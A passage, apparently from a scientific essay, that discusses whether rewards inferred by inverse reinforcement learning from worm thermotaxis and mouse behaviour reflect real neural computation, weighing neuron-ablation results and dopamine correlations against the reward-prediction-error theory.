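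This reply doesn't require a reward signal in the brain, just as explaining a horse's gallop by its energy use doesn't require the horse to feel that use. But Yamaguchi and colleagues call a behavioural strategy a "mechanistic component" of behaviour, which is a claim about what happens inside the worm. Their evidence comes from destroying temperature-sensing neurons. Worms without AFD neurons moved toward the cold, and their fitted value function no longer depended on the rate of change of temperature. Worms without AWC neurons steered normally. This supports the choice of state variables, since a worm needs AFD to use the rate of change, but it doesn't show that any neuron computes the reward.

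Dopamine recordings give more direct evidence about the reward. Markowitz and colleagues filmed mice wandering in an empty arena while measuring dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region. Ke and colleagues described each mouse's behaviour as a sequence of nine common actions, such as grooming and sniffing, and inferred a reward for moving from one to the next. In two of their five modes, the inferred rewards correlated with dopamine at 0.40 and 0.48. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used data from the same experiment and found a correlation of about 0.3 between average inferred reward and average dopamine.

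Correlations of this size mean that the inferred reward accounts for between 9% and 23% of the variation in dopamine. That is more than one would expect if the inferred reward were only an "as if" summary of behaviour, because the models used only behavioural data. But in the theory that Sejnowski and colleagues described in 1995, dopamine signals the prediction error, not the reward itself. An inferred reward comes with a value function, so researchers could calculate the prediction error at each step and test whether it matches the recordings better than the reward does.
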